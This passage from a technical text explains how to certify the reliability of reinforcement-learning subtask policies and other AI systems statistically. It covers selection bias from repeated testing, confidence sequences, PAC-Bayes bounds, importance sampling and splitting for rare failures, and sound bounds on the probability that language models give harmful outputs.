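Suppose a policy has levelled off at p = 0.98 and the requirement is 0.99. As calculated earlier, a single estimate has a 15% chance of reaching 0.99. If the policy stays at 0.98 for all ten rounds that the training budget allows, the chance that at least one estimate reaches 0.99 is 80%.

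The effect on a chain is much larger. Five such policies are not good enough for the labyrinth task. If the loop tested each one once, all five estimates would reach 0.99 about once in 14,000 attempts. With ten tries each, all five would reach it about a third of the time. This case is pessimistic because real policies spend most of their rounds improving. The close match between predicted and measured task success also suggests that nothing this bad happened in the labyrinth, although the loop has no protection against it.

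Choosing the best checkpoint causes a similar error, even without retraining or early stopping. Engineers often save copies of a policy during training, test them all and keep the one with the highest success rate. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, all with p = 0.95, and each gets 100 rollouts. The best one will have at least 99 successes 53% of the time. The ordinary 95% lower bound for 99 successes in 100 is 0.953, so the bound for the chosen checkpoint will be above its true success probability more than half the time.

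### A fresh final test

Freezing the policies after training and testing them on new rollouts removes both kinds of bias. The earlier estimates can be arbitrarily rough, because they are used only to choose which policies to test. The bound must then come from the new rollouts alone, since including the old ones would bring the lucky results back in.

A final test of 300 rollouts for each of the five subtasks adds 1,500 rollouts, which is little compared with training. The labyrinth runs met their requirement within 1.4 million steps, or 28 rounds, so they used up to 8,400 rollouts for estimates.

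*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) is a recent example. It looks for the messaging rule that uses the least communication while keeping a simulated robot team's success probability within five percentage points of its level with full communication. The search ran 300 to 1,000 episodes for each of many combinations of message types and sending rates. The study then fixed a list of 25 rules, ran each in 3,000 new scenarios and divided a 5% error allowance among the rules.

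For a team of eight robots, the search had produced a rule that let through about 94% of eligible messages. In the new scenarios, the team succeeded 94.7% of the time with this rule and 99.1% with full communication. The observed gap of 4.4 points was within the limit, but the upper confidence bound on the gap was 6.2 points, so the rule failed the test, although it may still be good enough. A rule that let through 99.2% of messages passed, with the team succeeding 96.3% of the time.

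If engineers retrain a policy that failed its final test and test it again at the same confidence level, they give an inadequate policy another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total probability of such an error at or below 0.05, they can decide in advance how to divide that allowance among the attempts, for example 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the second and so on, halving each time. Showing that p is at least 0.95 with no failures then takes 72 rollouts on the first attempt instead of 59, 86 on the second and 99 on the third. Engineers can use the failed test's rollouts for retraining, because the next attempt uses new ones.

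This works even though the later policies don't exist when the testing starts. Each test's error rate holds for whatever policy training has produced by then, and the chance that any of the tests wrongly passes a policy is at most the sum of their error rates.

Applying the same idea to every round of the loop would make a final test unnecessary, but it would require more rollouts. Dividing 0.05 equally among 28 rounds leaves about 0.0018 for each. Each round would then need 630 rollouts without a failure to show that p is at least 0.99, whereas a single final test needs 299.

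### Dividing the allowance over looks at one policy

If the policy stays the same, the tester can keep all the rollouts and needs to correct only for the number of times they check the results. If that number is known in advance, each check can get an equal share of α. If it is open-ended, later checks have to get smaller shares. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests explanations of how neural networks work internally, checks its results after every trial and gives the nth check a share of 6/(π²n²), so that the shares add up to 1.

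This method gives a much lower bound if the tester looks at the results after every rollout. After 300 successes in 300 rollouts, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound would be 0.952, compared with 0.990 for a single planned look. If the tester looked only after 75, 150 and 300 rollouts and used the same shares for these three looks, the bound would be 0.981.

The shares also have to suit the spacing of the looks. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the looks are evenly spaced and each gets a fixed fraction of the previous look's share, the intervals never shrink to zero. With a look every 100 rollouts and shares that halve each time, Hoeffding's margin stays above about 0.059 however long the test runs. With the same halving shares, the margin does shrink to zero if the number of rollouts between looks doubles each time.

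### A confidence sequence from bets

Dividing the allowance treats the looks as if they were separate experiments. A confidence sequence makes better use of the overlap between them. It is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, L₃, … such that

Pr(Lₙ ≤ p for every n) ≥ 1 − α

Because all the bounds in a confidence sequence hold at once, the tester can check the results after every rollout, stop for any reason, or continue a test that seemed finished. Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs them from a gambling game, a method that also works for scores between 0 and 1.

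In the game for pass-or-fail rollouts, a gambler doubts that the success probability p equals a candidate value q. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets all of the current wealth on each rollout, splitting it between success and failure. A winning bet on success pays 1/q times the stake, and a winning bet on failure pays 1/(1 − q) times. If the gambler puts a share u on success, a success multiplies the wealth by u/q and a failure multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − q).

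If p really equals q, the average multiplier is

q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = u + (1 − u) = 1

so no betting strategy gains or loses on average. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is a martingale. Ville's inequality states that a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The reason is simple. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The average wealth is still 1, so the gambler can't have 20 more than one time in 20.

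If the gambler's wealth reaches 20 at any time, the tester can therefore reject q at 95% confidence. The tester plays the game for every value of q using the same rollouts, and the lower bound is the smallest q for which the gambler's wealth has never reached 20. This bound exceeds p only if the wealth reaches 20 in the game where q = p, which has a probability of at most 5%.

The gambler can choose u in any way that uses only earlier rollouts. For subtasks it makes sense to start with a high value and adjust it as results come in. After s successes in n rollouts, let

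u = (99 + s) / (100 + n)

as if the gambler had already seen 99 successes and one failure. With f failures so far, multiplying all the payoffs gives

wealth = 99 · f! / [(99 + s)(100 + s) ⋯ (99 + n)] ÷ [q^s · (1 − q)^f]

In this run, rollouts 31 and 200 fail and all the others succeed. The last column gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which would be valid only if the tester had planned to look at the results only once, at that point.

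| Rollouts | Failures | Wealth against q = 0.95 | Lower bound, valid at any time | Lower bound, single look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.897 | 0.905 |
| 31 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.897 | 0.856 |
| 122 | 1 | 20.2 | 0.950 | 0.962 |
| 300 | 2 | about 5,500 | 0.972 | 0.979 |

The gambler loses most of the wealth when rollout 31 fails, because only 1/130 of it was bet on failure. The lower bound stays at 0.897 because earlier bounds in the sequence remain valid. By rollout 122, the tester can stop and claim that p is at least 0.95. After 300 rollouts, the freedom to look at any time has lowered the bound by only 0.007.

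The betting strategy affects how many rollouts the test takes, but not whether the bound is valid. If no rollout fails, this gambler rules out 0.95 after 69 rollouts. A gambler who starts with no opinion, at u = 1/2, needs 158. A gambler who always bets everything on success needs 59, the same as in the plan that allows no failures, but loses everything if a single rollout fails. The tester has to choose the strategy before the test, because choosing it to fit the results would break the guarantee.

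A confidence sequence corrects only for repeated looks at the results of one policy. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which uses confidence sequences to evaluate game-playing agents, assumes a fixed agent and fixed opponents. After retraining, the tester has to start a new sequence with its own share of the error allowance.

### The flawed proofs and the 50-fold saving

Kueffner and colleagues developed their methods for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent chooses actions and chance determines the results. The high-level model of the labyrinth is a Markov decision process. The task is to find the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal when the probabilities of the individual steps are unknown. Most programs for this problem sample some steps, compute confidence intervals, solve the model, and repeat until the answer is precise enough.

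They identify six earlier works that use the full error allowance in every repetition, including two that members of the team co-wrote. The proofs in these works wrongly assume that only the last set of intervals matters because the program ignores the earlier ones. The program stops because of what the last intervals contain, so they are not a random sample of all the intervals it could have produced. The proofs therefore don't support the guarantee, though the programs' results may still be correct. The only earlier method they consider sound dates from 2019, and its published code contained a bug in how it divided the allowance.

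They then compared 20 methods on standard benchmark models, running each method ten times per model for at most 120 seconds per run. Each method's score is the number of samples it needed relative to the best method on the same model, averaged over the models. The 2019 method, which they had reprogrammed and corrected, scored 50, and they based their claim that their implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average on this score. Their best single method scored 1.3, so it needed about 38 times fewer samples than the 2019 method.

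Most of this saving doesn't come from confidence sequences. A method statistically similar to the 2019 one, but with much smaller batches between looks, scored 22. The best method that kept the old cycle of sampling and solving scored 5.9. In the new program, which updates its plan continually and samples where the plan needs data, a Clopper–Pearson interval with a halved allowance at each look scored 1.6, and the betting method with a neutral start scored 1.5. A tester with a single frozen subtask shouldn't expect a 50-fold saving, and can divide the allowance over a few well-spaced looks without losing much.

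### Guarantees from training data

All the remedies so far require new rollouts. Results from training usually can't replace them, because training selected the policy for doing well in exactly those situations. PAC-Bayes theory makes an exception possible by charging for the selection. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning close to the truth with high confidence.)

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, an extended version of a 2018 conference paper, apply it to robots. Before seeing any data, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior. Training on N randomly drawn environments then produces a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

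true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N )

where KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution. It is zero if P = P₀. With 50 equally likely policies, it rises to ln 50, about 3.9, if training settles on just one. The bound holds for every possible P at once, so training can search for the P that makes the bound as low as possible.

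One test used a simulated vehicle that steers among 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles using a depth sensor. The vehicle had 50 candidate policies, which differed in how sharply they turned away from obstacles. With 100 training environments, a tighter form of the bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 82.2% with 99% confidence. The actual rate in 100,000 further environments was about 91.3%. With 10,000 training environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4% and the actual rate was 91.7%.

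A fresh test in 100 new environments would not have narrowed the nine-point gap found with 100 environments. For 91 successes in such a test, the 99% Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.821. The training environments may have been slightly easy, since the formula implies a failure rate of at most 5% in them.

With so few candidates, dividing the error allowance among them corrects for the selection equally well. If the best of the 50 policies had succeeded in 95 of the 100 training environments, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound with an allowance of 0.01/50 would be 0.826. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the policies form a continuous range, so that there is no finite number to divide the allowance by. The correction also lowers the bound more in that case. When Majumdar and colleagues let training adjust ten steering parameters freely, the guaranteed success rate from 100 environments was 77.6%, while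 the actual rate was about 92.5%.

Training data can support such a guarantee only if the prior doesn't depend on that data, the environments are independent draws from the distribution in which the robot will work, and the engineer can run the final policies in all of them. The bound also applies to policies drawn at random from P and averages over environments, whereas the composition theorem needs a bound for every entry state. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't meet these conditions, because the policy's changing behaviour determines what data it collects. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that typical reinforcement learning violates the basic inequality's assumptions of independent data and bounded losses.

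*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by freezing the policy and collecting 100 new episodes. The method splits these into up to six parts and uses what is learned from each part as the prior for the next. The resulting certificates closely tracked the errors in 100 separate episodes, particularly for well-trained policies. But they bound the error of a network that predicts the policy's total reward, so a policy that consistently fails could still get a tight bound if the network predicts its low reward accurately. The paper leaves certifying a policy during training to future research.

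In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues compute a lower bound on the expected reward during training and use it to guide learning. In simulations of four walking robots, the bound tightened as the policies improved, and their algorithm's performance remained competitive with that of the standard algorithm. Because consecutive steps are dependent, the bound includes the mixing time, which is the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. They have to estimate this from the data, and an estimate that is too low makes the bound too optimistic. They therefore choose cautious values, but the stated confidence doesn't cover the chance that even these are too low. The algorithm also uses the bound to update its policies every 20,000 steps, while the theorem covers a single set of trajectories. An engineer who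 stopped training at the first satisfactory bound would have to divide the error allowance among all the bounds computed up to then.

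## Certifying subtasks that fail rarely

A task made of 100 equally reliable subtasks succeeds with probability 0.99 only if each subtask fails no more than about once in 10,000 rollouts. Systems that are used heavily need even lower failure probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a language model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will give about one harmful answer a day if it receives a million queries a day.

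An ordinary test plan can certify failure probabilities this low, but it needs so many rollouts that testers look for shortcuts. Several shortcuts give good estimates with a small fraction of the rollouts, but few of them give valid confidence bounds.

### The rule of three

Write q = 1 − p for the failure probability. For a small q, the earlier formula for a plan with no allowed failures gives about 3/q rollouts at 95% confidence. Turned around, n rollouts without a failure show that

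q ≤ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which approximates the Clopper–Pearson bound when every trial succeeds. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up, and at 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

To convert rollouts into hours, the table uses about 2.5 seconds per rollout for the simulator and two minutes, including the reset, for a robot. The simulator figure follows from results in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), which tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall.

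| Failure probability to rule out | Rollouts without a failure | Simulator time | Robot time | Extra rollouts to allow one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 13 minutes | 10 hours | 174 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 21 hours | 1,000 hours (6 weeks) | about 17,500 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 2,100 hours (87 days) | 100,000 hours (11 years) | about 1.75 million |

Running a hundred simulators in parallel would cut the 87 days to 21 hours. Testing on a hundred robots would still take six weeks, and the robots would have to be similar enough to share one success probability.

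Allowing one failure raises the number of rollouts required by 58%. To certify a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, that means another 580 hours on the robot. The tester has to decide before the test whether to allow a failure. If a policy fails once in a test of 29,956 rollouts that allowed no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 1 in 6,300.

Measuring a small probability takes many more runs than showing that it is below a limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size takes ten million runs. That many runs would produce about 100 failures, and the precision depends on the number of failures.

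### Importance sampling

Plain sampling takes many rollouts because nearly all of them succeed and provide little information. Importance sampling runs more rollouts in the situations where failures are likely, then reweights the results to correct for this.

Suppose a robot carries a tray across a room, and the floor is wet in one rollout out of 1,000. The policy fails on 10% of wet floors and never on dry ones, so q = 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. A plain test of 1,000 rollouts would include about one wet floor and would show no failures 90% of the time. With importance sampling, the steps are:

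1. Choose a proposal, which is a new distribution of starting states that makes failures more common. Here, the tester wets the floor in half of the rollouts.
2. Run the policy from starting states drawn from the proposal.
3. Give each rollout a weight, equal to the real probability of its starting state divided by the probability under the proposal. This is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for a wet floor and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for a dry one.
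4. Count each failure as its weight and each success as zero, and take the average over all the rollouts.

In 1,000 rollouts, about 500 floors are wet and the policy fails on about 50 of them. The estimate is then 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. It is correct on average for any proposal that covers all the failures, because the proposal cancels out. If P(x) is the real probability of starting state x, Q(x) its probability under the proposal and f(x) the policy's failure probability there, then the average weighted result is

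Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x) = Σ P(x) · f(x) = q

Weighting reduces the variance of a rollout by a factor of 526. A plain rollout has variance q(1 − q), or about 10⁻⁴, and a weighted rollout has variance 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.002² − q² = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. The 1,000 weighted rollouts therefore estimate q as precisely as 526,000 plain ones.

### A confident wrong answer

Suppose the policy also fails on dry floors, 3 times in 10,000, which raises q to 0.0004. The tester believes the policy fails only on wet floors, and so wets the floor in 99.9% of the rollouts.

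In 1,000 rollouts, about 100 fail on wet floors, each with a weight of about 0.001. The estimate is about 0.0001, and the usual 95% interval is 0.00008 to 0.00012. The true value is four times the estimate, far outside this narrow interval. Only about one of the rollouts had a dry floor, and the chance that any dry-floor rollout failed is about 1 in 3,300. If one had, its weight of 999 would have pushed the estimate to about 1. The method is still unbiased, because over many repetitions the rare huge estimates balance the low ones. But nearly every tester who uses it gets an answer that is far too low, with no sign of a problem in the data.

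*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen with a natural proposal. In its example, a disturbance X follows the standard normal distribution, and the system fails if X goes above an upper limit or below a lower one. The proposal centres the samples on the upper limit. Suppose the limits are 4 and −3. The estimate then settles near 0.00003, the probability that X exceeds 4, while the true failure probability is 0.0014. The samples miss the more common type of failure, yet the measured error still looks small. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, a 2014 paper on a rival method, also warns that importance sampling can do worse than plain sampling when the rare event has several likely causes.

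### A valid bound for weighted rollouts

A common precaution is to draw some of the starting states from the real distribution. If a share s comes from the distribution that targets failures and the rest from the real one, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − s). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive a bound that is valid for any number of rollouts N:

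q ≤ Z̄ + √(2V · ln(2/α) / N) + 7W · ln(2/α) / (3(N − 1))

Here Z̄ is the average weighted result, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and α is the error allowance. (The theorem in the paper prints the last term under the square root by mistake, but the derivation makes clear that it belongs outside.)

The bound is much higher than the estimate unless N is large. In the tray example with half the floors wet, the largest weight is 1.998. After 1,000 rollouts with 50 failures, the estimate is 0.0001 but the 95% upper bound is 0.017. A plain test of 1,000 rollouts without a failure would have given an upper bound of 0.003.

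Almost all of the 0.017 comes from the last term, which accounts for possible failures with large weights that haven't appeared yet. With no observed failures, the bound is 8.6W/N, compared with 3/N for plain sampling. The betting method from the previous section can reduce the 8.6 to about 3. It works here because dividing the weighted results by W puts them between 0 and 1.

No method can reduce the number of rollouts much further without extra assumptions. For example, showing that dry-floor failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 rollouts on dry floors, however many the tester runs on wet ones. Importance sampling saves rollouts when measuring failures whose causes are known, but it can't rule out unknown causes with fewer rollouts than plain sampling.

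Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million rollouts and an error allowance of one in a million, their upper bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from the binomial distribution. The true failure probability was about 0.0137, so their bound was clearly tighter. But this policy fails in more than 1 in 100 rollouts. With the same 15% share for the targeted distribution, certifying a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take about 101,000 rollouts without a failure, over three times as many as plain sampling.

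Estimating a failure rate can take far fewer samples when the failures are concentrated. Kim and colleagues tested three language models on school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. A model failed on a version if most of its K answers were wrong. The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of one model's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

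Kim and colleagues found a proposal distribution using the cross-entropy method, which samples some inputs, shifts the proposal towards those that failed, and repeats. In the best case, this reduced the number of model runs needed for the same precision by a factor of 156. In another case, the factor rose from 3.7 with K = 4 to 16.4 with K = 16, because majority voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones. But the method can't improve the proposal until some inputs fail, and they left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures. They could also check their intervals against a large store of answers generated beforehand, which a tester with a new policy wouldn't have.

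### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare stages. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* traces the method to the 1950s, to work by Kahn and Harris on particles and by the Rosenbluths on polymers.

Suppose the labyrinth agent has to cross a room and enters the lava once in 10,000 rollouts. The tester defines three stages: coming within two squares of the lava, coming within one square, and entering it.

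1. The tester runs 1,000 rollouts from the entry states. In 50 of them the agent comes within two squares of the lava, and the tester saves the simulator's state at that moment, including the time left.
2. Restarting each of the 50 saved states 20 times gives another 1,000 runs. The agent comes within one square in 40 of them.
3. Restarting each of those 40 states 25 times gives 1,000 more runs, and the agent enters the lava in 50.

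The estimated failure probability is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.0001. The stage probabilities multiply for the same reason that success rates multiply in a chain of subtasks. The restarted runs differ because 10% of the agent's actions misfire. Splitting took 3,000 runs, most of them shorter than a full rollout. With 3,000 plain rollouts, there would have been a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

The method needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, so it doesn't work on a real robot. It also needs a measure of how close a run is to failing. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies the method to neural networks, using a score that reaches zero when the network violates a stated property.

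The binomial bounds from earlier don't apply to the stages, because runs restarted from the same state are correlated. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) makes this explicit by splitting each stage's count according to where runs entered the stage. Even a correlation of 0.1 between runs from the same state would make the 1,000 runs in step 2 equivalent to about 345 independent ones. The tester can repeat the whole procedure and compute an interval from the variation in the estimates, but that interval is only approximate. Hoeffding's inequality would give a valid interval, but its margin after 100 repetitions would be 0.122, which is too wide to be useful.

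Walter's *Moving Particles* (2014) describes an idealised version that has no fixed stages and does have an exact confidence interval. The tester starts with a random rollout and repeatedly replaces it with a random one that comes closer to failure, until one fails. Each replacement multiplies the remaining probability by a random number between 0 and 1, so the number of replacements follows a Poisson distribution with mean ln(1/q), where q is the failure probability. If q is 1 in 10,000, the mean is 9.2.

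If the tester does this for 100 rollouts and needs 921 replacements in total, the estimate of q is 0.0001 and the exact 95% upper bound is 0.00016. However, it is hard to draw a replacement at random from all the rollouts that came closer to failure. In practice, testers make small random changes to existing rollouts, which only approximates such a draw, so the bound is no longer exact.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. They generate 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the most extreme responses. The least extreme of these responses sets a cutoff, and they alter the 100 prompts to get 900 new ones whose responses also reach it. They repeat this until enough responses exceed a chosen limit. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning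 effort, the cutoffs were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and the limit was 6,000. The estimated probability of exceeding the limit was 0.00023, based on 3,700 prompts.

They compared their method with plain sampling in four cases where this was feasible. In each case, the average of five runs fell within the Clopper–Pearson interval. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. They also warn that ties between responses can bias the result, for example when many responses have the same length.

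The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have a further problem. The method assumes that a prompt always gets the same response, but these models ran with random sampling. Some prompts may therefore have survived a stage by luck and might get a short response next time.

The result also depends heavily on the distribution of prompts. One model exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts from one distribution and 0.93% from another. A subtask's failure probability likewise depends heavily on the distribution of its entry states.

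Splitting can also miss a type of failure altogether. For example, a labyrinth agent that runs out of time far from the lava fails without passing through any of the stages. Arief and colleagues warn that if the restarted runs don't spread out enough to reach all the failures, splitting can underestimate the failure probability without any visible sign.

### Searching for failures

Engineers often want to find a failure so they can study it and retrain the policy. Finding one is much easier than measuring how often failures happen, and Uesato and colleagues treat the two as separate problems.

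One approach is to train a network to predict, from the starting state, the chance that the policy will fail. A well-trained policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network is trained on data from earlier versions of the policy, which failed more often. This works if the earlier versions failed in similar situations. To search for a failure, an evaluator draws many starting states, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats the process.

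For the humanoid, this method found a fall after 33 episodes in the median case, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The search took six minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For a simulated racing car, it took five episodes instead of 1,000.

These numbers don't directly measure the failure probability. One fall in 33 episodes would suggest a failure rate of 3%, which is over 3,000 times too high because the search picked the most dangerous starting states. A search can also miss failures entirely. A simpler search, which retried the situations where the policy had failed during training, found none for one of the five humanoid policies, even though that policy could still fall.

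To estimate the failure probability, Uesato and colleagues use the predictor as a proposal for importance sampling. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of P(x)² f(x)/Q(x), which is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). They therefore weight P(x) by the square root of the predicted failure probability, or a similar power. This reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three, at 95% confidence, from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid and from 11,000 to 750 for the car.

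They could verify this only because they had also run the humanoid 20 million times. The method gives no finite-sample bound, and they acknowledge that it will often underestimate the risk if the predictor overlooks some failures. They suggest running plain sampling alongside it and using the plain result if several failures appear.

An engineer who only needs to choose between policies can accept such estimates more readily. Of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, 36 never failed during plain testing, so those results could not be used to rank them. The weighted estimates helped pick a policy more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using plain testing.

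*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) discusses when a tester can stop looking for failures. One option is to stop once the tester has high confidence that the failure probability is below a limit. Other criteria measure how much of the range of possible disturbances or reachable states the tests have covered. Finding no failures is not enough by itself to meet any of these criteria.

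Arief and colleagues later tried to turn learned predictions into bounds by training a classifier to outline the situations in which a system fails. They assume that making a disturbance more severe never turns a failure into a success. Any situation milder than one the system survived must then be safe, so they can draw the outline to include every failure. Importance sampling over this outline estimates an upper limit on the failure probability. If the classifier is poor, the limit is higher than necessary but still valid. However, the method depends on the assumption about severity, which learned policies can violate. A robot might recover from a large push by taking a step, but fall after a smaller push that doesn't trigger the step.

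### Probability bounds for language models

Unlike a robot, a language model gives the tester the exact probability of each output. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Angell and colleagues use these probabilities for importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples per request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The approach resembles Uesato and colleagues' use of weaker policies.

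Their first experiment showed the need for repeated sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each of 313 harmful requests, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

These are estimates without a guarantee, and some are far too small to check. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for a reworded version it was 0.0015. The finite-sample bound of Dietrich and colleagues wouldn't help much, because mixing the original model into the altered one limits the weight per token, but the weights multiply. With a limit of 2 per token, a 20-token answer can have a weight of about a million.

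*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to a fixed prompt. Plain sampling usually gives only the trivial lower bound of zero, because harmful responses are too rare to appear in the sample. In one experiment with Phi-4, plain sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced about 12 responses, none of them harmful, and the 95% confidence interval for the probability of harm ran from 0 to 0.264.

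Their method searches the tree of possible responses instead of sampling responses. Suppose a model begins its response with "Sure" with probability 0.001, and the next word makes the response harmful with probability 0.3. The search adds 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 to its total. It chooses which branches to explore by their probability and by how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful text. Every harmful branch it finds adds to the total, and branches it hasn't explored can only add more. The total is therefore a true lower bound, with no error allowance, even if the search chooses its branches badly.

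With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the method gave a lower bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4 at the standard sampling temperature. For a similar request to Llama 3.2 3B, the highest bound was about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Each experiment covered many settings and took about an hour on one Nvidia H100 processor. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities and activations. The bound is only as meaningful as the test for harm, which in these two experiments was whether the response contained any of three chemical names.

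A lower bound on the probability of harm gives an upper bound on the probability of success, but the composition theorem requires a lower bound on success. The harm bound can therefore show that a model fails a requirement, but not that it meets one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the harm probability could be anywhere between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and about 0.05. Adding up the probabilities of harmless responses in the same way would give a lower bound on success. However, to show that p is at least 0.9999, the search would have to find harmless responses that make up at least 99.99% of the total probability, which is impractical for all but the shortest or most predictable responses.

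### Proofs based on a model of the dynamics

If the tester knows exactly how the environment behaves, they can use a proof instead of rollouts. The labyrinth has 1,600 states and known misfire probabilities, so a computer could calculate each subtask's success probability exactly. But robots have continuous positions and speeds, so there are infinitely many states to check.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, handle this with a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. For each subtask, they train a policy together with a function V that assigns a danger level to every state x. The function has to meet four conditions:

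- V(x) is never negative.
- V(x) is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is some number above 1.
- Until the agent reaches its target, each step from a state with V(x) ≤ λ lowers V by at least a fixed amount ε on average.

The danger level starts at 1 or less and tends to fall, so the chance that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. The same argument limits the gambler's wealth in the betting method. The danger level can't keep falling forever because it is never negative, so the agent must eventually reach the target unless the danger level reaches λ first. The agent therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

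Žikelić and colleagues improve this bound by using the fact that danger can't rise to λ all at once. If V can increase by at most d in one step, reaching an unsafe state takes at least N = (λ − 1)/d steps, rounded down. If V also falls on average to at most a fraction γ of its value at each step, the bound becomes

p ≥ 1 − γ^N / λ

For λ = 100, d = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this raises the guaranteed success probability from 0.99 to 0.9986.

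The guarantee holds for every starting state in the region, as the composition theorem requires, and has no sampling error. The bounds for several subtasks can therefore be multiplied without dividing an error allowance among them.

One test of the method used a square of nine rooms, where an agent must get from the bottom left to the top right without touching certain walls. The agent moves up to 0.1 room widths per step in each direction, plus a random disturbance. A single policy trained for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and the method couldn't prove any guarantee for it. With the task split into subtasks and a limit of four hours for each, the method proved lower bounds on the success probability of nine subtasks, ranging from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best route used three subtasks with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave a guarantee of 33.0% for the whole task.

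The policies probably perform much better than this, since none of the plotted runs along the route touched a wall. If a subtask succeeded in 300 out of 300 rollouts, sampling would give a much higher lower bound, 0.990 at 95% confidence. Collecting those rollouts in such a simple simulation would take minutes at most. But this bound holds only on average over starting states and has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the rollouts need a time limit.

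A proof also depends on its equations. The method of Žikelić and colleagues requires a formula for the dynamics and the exact distribution of the disturbances, and the guarantee may not hold if either is wrong. Dietrich and colleagues took a set of starting states from which, according to a formula that assumed a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car can always brake in time to avoid hitting the one in front. When the simulated car could decelerate at only 3 metres per second squared, it crashed from 0.845% of those states. A test of 300 rollouts would have had a 92% chance of producing at least one crash.

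## Choosing the confidence level for each subtask

The composition theorem requires every subtask bound to be correct, and the chance that at least one bound is too high grows with the number of subtasks. For 95% confidence in a task made of six subtasks, the tester needs about 99.2% confidence in each bound. That takes about 60% more rollouts per subtask than 95% would.

### Six bounds at 95% confidence each

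Suppose a tester computes a 95% lower bound for each of six subtasks from separate rollouts. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of exceeding the subtask's true success probability, so the chance that the high-level model contains at least one bound that is too high can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26.5%.

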